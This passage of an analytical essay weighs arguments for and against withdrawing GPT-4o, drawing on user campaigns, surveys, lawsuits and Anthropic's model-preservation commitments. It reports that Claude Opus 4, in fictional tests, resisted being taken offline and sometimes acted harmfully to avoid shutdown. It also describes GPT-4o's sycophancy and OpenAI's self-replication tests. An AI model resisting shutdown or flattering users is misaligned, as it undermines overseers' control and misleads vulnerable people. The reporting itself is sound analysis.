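In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

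| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, while in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Wu used GPT-4o mini to label the posts. In a sample of 200 posts, labels from five models and one human researcher agreed fairly well on the reasons. Wu hasn't yet run the same checks on the demands, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

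### Did GPT-4o help people?

The #keep4o campaigners' most serious claim is that GPT-4o helped people who had few alternatives. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the model a "cognitive bridge" that disabled and neurodivergent people could use to save energy for other parts of their lives. It also reports a survey of 604 users, in which three quarters said the model had increased their connections with other people and only 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view.

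These accounts are good evidence that GPT-4o helped some people, but a campaign's survey can't show how often it helped or harmed. People it helped are more likely to reply, and some of those it allegedly harmed most have died and can't. As an invented example, suppose that, of 10,000 users, the model helps 7,000, makes no difference to 2,500 and harms 500. If one in ten of those it helped reply, along with one in fifty of those it didn't affect and one in a hundred of those it harmed, there will be 755 replies. Only five will report harm, which is less than 1% of replies, although the model harmed 5% of users.

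The argument that users should be free to choose their model doesn't depend on the survey. Adults are allowed to drink, gamble and follow bad advice, and many resent a company deciding which program is good for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote in a post that Lai quotes. The best reply is that GPT-4o could damage the judgement users need to make that choice. Someone the model has convinced that nobody else understands them is badly placed to decide whether to keep talking to it. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

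That reply applies only to some users, and nobody has published what proportion. Even users who choose freely can't oblige a company to offer a product forever, but they can fairly expect it to keep its promises about notice, which OpenAI arguably didn't do.

Removing a model abruptly can also do harm. In August 2025 people wrote posts about losing a friend, and one regretted not being able to say goodbye. Lai points out that people write posts for an audience, so the posts can't show how severe or lasting the distress was. The campaigners overstate Lai's findings when they say the study established a "neurological" form of bereavement, since it analysed only what people had written.

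Users' distress at losing a model is a better argument for withdrawing it slowly than for keeping it indefinitely. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Such transfers need care, because moving months of delusional conversations to the new model may carry the delusion over too.

### What researchers and businesses lose

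Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments and to compare models with their successors. Wu's study, for example, used GPT-4o mini to label its posts, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down in the API in January 2027. After that, another researcher could label the same posts with a different model but couldn't repeat the original procedure exactly.

GPT-4o is a worse case because outside researchers can no longer examine the model at the centre of the lawsuits and the campaign. OpenAI has closed the API alias for the later version that people used in ChatGPT and, as Wu notes, never released a dated snapshot of it.

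None of this requires the model to stay publicly available, because a company can give researchers private access. But the weights alone wouldn't reproduce what ChatGPT's users experienced. GPT-4o behaved quite differently in the app and through the API, so a useful archive would also need the system prompts and a record of how the router and memory worked.

Businesses want stable behaviour. In August 2025, one person posted that GPT-4o had been a partner in their creative business and that its sudden loss was "a huge blow". The need for stability is a strong argument for fixed snapshots and long notice before withdrawal, but a weaker one for permanent access, especially if the product is a companion app that may be exposing vulnerable people to known dangers.

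### The case for withdrawal

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, Meetali Jain said in the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that the model had harmed scores of people and that OpenAI had known from the beginning that it was particularly dangerous. Jain's organisation represents some of the people suing OpenAI, and her claims are still allegations. The comparisons between GPT-4o and its later successors are firmer evidence.

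Running many models is also expensive. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. A company has to load each model onto its own set of chips and keep spare capacity for busy periods, so even an unpopular model takes up expensive hardware. Safety work adds to the cost, because someone has to test each model and tailor some of the safeguards to it.

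OpenAI probably made savings by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, even though it kept the model in the API. The API snapshots were older versions with different weights, so OpenAI could probably stop running the ChatGPT version altogether once the last business customers lost access in April.

Delay may make withdrawal harder too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators have a limited period to control how such models behave before people's attachment to them spreads. This matters most for a popular default model. After August 2025 only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so probably few people were forming new attachments to it, though existing ones could still deepen.

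The best objection to withdrawing a model is that withdrawal only helps people who move to something safer. OpenAI's second removal of GPT-4o was therefore far easier to justify than its first, because by then the company had clearly safer models to offer. Even so, some people looked for GPT-4o in third-party apps, and others may have switched to a competitor's model that was no safer.

### Can a company keep the model and reduce the harm?

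A safety router is the obvious compromise because it lets most conversations continue with the old model. But it works only when the detector notices the danger, and many users disliked having their choice of model overridden. The campaigners' survey also suggests that disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during a crisis so that it wouldn't switch models. The survey can't show how common this was, but if many people did it, the router drove away some of those it was meant to protect.

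Restricting the model to verified adults would keep it from teenagers, who have the weakest claim to choose for themselves. But most of the people in the best-known lawsuits over GPT-4o were adults, including eight of the ten described above. Those cases aren't a representative sample, but they show that an age check would leave much of the problem unsolved. The campaigners also want a "Safety Waiver" that would let adults turn the router off. A waiver might protect OpenAI from some lawsuits, but a person who signs it while well and becomes manic a month later would still be at risk.

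Retraining the model deals with the danger more directly, but probably wouldn't satisfy many campaigners. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to OpenAI changing the model's behaviour, including through safety mechanisms and routing. Some of the traits people loved, such as GPT-4o's readiness to declare affection and to agree, were also close to what made it risky. OpenAI has in effect tried retraining by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more of GPT-4o's warmth. That could satisfy people who complained that GPT-5 wrote badly or sounded cold, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who believes that a particular companion exists only in the old weights.

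The easiest way to update an older model is to change its system prompt. According to the #keep4o movement, OpenAI did this to GPT-4o after announcing its retirement, so that the model would present the move to a successor as "positive, safe, and beneficial". OpenAI's release notes don't mention such a change. If the campaigners are right, OpenAI was still willing to edit the prompt in the model's last two weeks, which makes any earlier failure to add instructions about delusions harder to excuse.

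Limiting access to approved researchers avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers are few, know what they are studying, and seldom turn to the model for comfort. However, this does not help the people who miss GPT-4o, so it is a form of withdrawal that does less harm to science.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

Anthropic made its promise to keep the weights of its public models on 4 November 2025. The promise also covers every model that the company uses heavily for its own work from then on. Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step" and gave four reasons for it:

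- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic describes as the most speculative reason.

In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it was about to be taken offline, especially if its successor didn't share its values. It mostly used ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that a model will have less reason to resist retirement if retirement isn't permanent. This could work only if future models learn of the promise, through their training data or otherwise, and believe it. Anthropic acknowledges that training also has to change how models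 respond to being replaced.

The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about how future models should be built and used, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and for more support for users who had grown fond of a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for people changing models. Giving those users more support seems sensible whether or not the model has any experiences.

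Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to all paying users of its app, and to API customers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model's character unusually compelling and that it had been the company's "most aligned model" when it came out in March 2024. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company began publishing its essays.

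Some observers found this too much, as the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* shows. Anthropic warns that the interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences because the context can bias the answers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the original promise and wanted Anthropic to go further by finding practical ways to keep some access to old models.

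Opus 3 is a limited precedent for GPT-4o. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 partly because it considered the model well behaved, while GPT-4o was known for sycophancy. But Anthropic reported no results from newer safety tests when it announced the exception, and Opus 3 was released without the company's later weapons classifiers. A model's good reputation from 2024 doesn't show how it would do on tests written since. Anthropic also didn't promise to treat other models the same way, and by the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more from its API. It says in its documentation that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

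### Should OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights?

If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and no company could retire it again. In February 2026, the #keep4o movement asked OpenAI to publish the weights of only the parts of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that handle text. A petition called *Save GPT-4o* asked for GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence.

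The idea of publishing GPT-4o's weights started with little support. In Wu's data, which ends in March, only 3.5% of posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. By 11 October 2026, the petition to publish the weights had 472 signatures, while an older one asking OpenAI to keep the model available had 23,930. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 covered the campaign in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), whose title translates roughly as "Eight months after its removal, the effort to save GPT-4o is somehow still going".

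In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, made a more formal proposal. According to 量子位, the coalition asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows anyone to modify and sell the software. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition wanted it to at least promise not to delete the model. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

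According to 量子位, the coalition argues that GPT-4o should be safe to publish because OpenAI rated it low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives those three ratings but also rates a fourth category of risk.

| Category | OpenAI's rating | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | The model solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level |
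| Biological threats | Low | Experts and novices answered questions about making a threat, some with a version trained not to refuse |
| Autonomy | Low | The model failed all 100 attempts at copying and sustaining itself without help |
| Persuasion | Medium, by a small margin | Its political messages beat those of professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |

OpenAI uses a model's highest category rating as its overall rating, so it classified GPT-4o as medium risk, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release.

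The coalition has a fairly good case on weapons and hacking. OpenAI's biological tests included a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, which is close to what an attacker could make from published weights. Better downloadable models have also appeared since 2024, so GPT-4o would probably add little to what criminals can already get. The persuasion rating isn't a strong objection either, because the result was borderline and OpenAI measured changes in political opinion rather than the effect of months of private conversation.

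The ratings barely cover the harm that made GPT-4o notorious. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in the 2024 report, after seeing testers send the model messages such as "This is our last day together." It thought these cases looked harmless and promised more study, but didn't score the risk. It introduced its standard tests for delusions and emotional reliance more than a year later. The ratings also date from August 2024, seven months before the version the coalition wants. A low score for hacking doesn't show that a later version is safe for someone who is losing touch with reality.

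Publishing the weights would also be irreversible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers models it did publish, explains that attackers can train away a released model's refusals, and that OpenAI can then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025. If it had published that version's weights, copies would still be in use. Published weights would also lack the protections that OpenAI had built around the model in ChatGPT.

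A non-commercial licence for GPT-4o would help researchers more than the people who miss the model. OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-4o is, but it is probably too big for most home computers, so those people would need a company to run it for them, and the licence would rule out most such companies. But Apache 2.0 would let any firm sell GPT-4o as a companion, with whatever safeguards it chose to add.

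In October 2026, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed a narrower release, in which OpenAI would publish only the finished weights and keep its training data and methods secret. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers the model too old to offer but too valuable to give away. Both can be true, because competitors can still learn useful things from a model that is unprofitable to run, particularly as OpenAI said in January 2026 that ChatGPT's voice and image features used similar base models.

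The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete GPT-4o, is much easier to support. It would cost OpenAI little and expose nobody to the model. It would also keep proper research possible, including research on what went wrong.

### Which facts would change the answer?

People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how much comfort to many users justifies a grave harm to a few. But several disputes are about measurable questions, and usually only OpenAI has the data.

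The most important unknown is how people fared with GPT-4o compared with its replacements. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. It could publish the same estimates for people who mainly used GPT-4o, before and after the model's withdrawal on 13 February 2026. A fall in signs of crisis would support the withdrawal, while a rise would support the claim that the removal itself did harm. The comparison would miss people who left ChatGPT, so OpenAI would also need to survey some of them.

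The case for keeping GPT-4o behind a router depends on how many dangerous conversations the detector catches. If it caught 95%, including those in which the danger builds up slowly, offering the model to informed adults would be fairly easy to defend, but at 50% it would not be. OpenAI would also have to say what serving one more model costs, because it would have less reason to withdraw GPT-4o if it could afford to keep it safely.

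OpenAI could more easily test whether an update would satisfy GPT-4o's users, by letting volunteers talk to the original and a safer, retrained version without knowing which was which. Retraining would be a real alternative to withdrawal if most volunteers couldn't tell the difference or liked the retrained version as much, but not if they reliably preferred the original because it agreed with them more.
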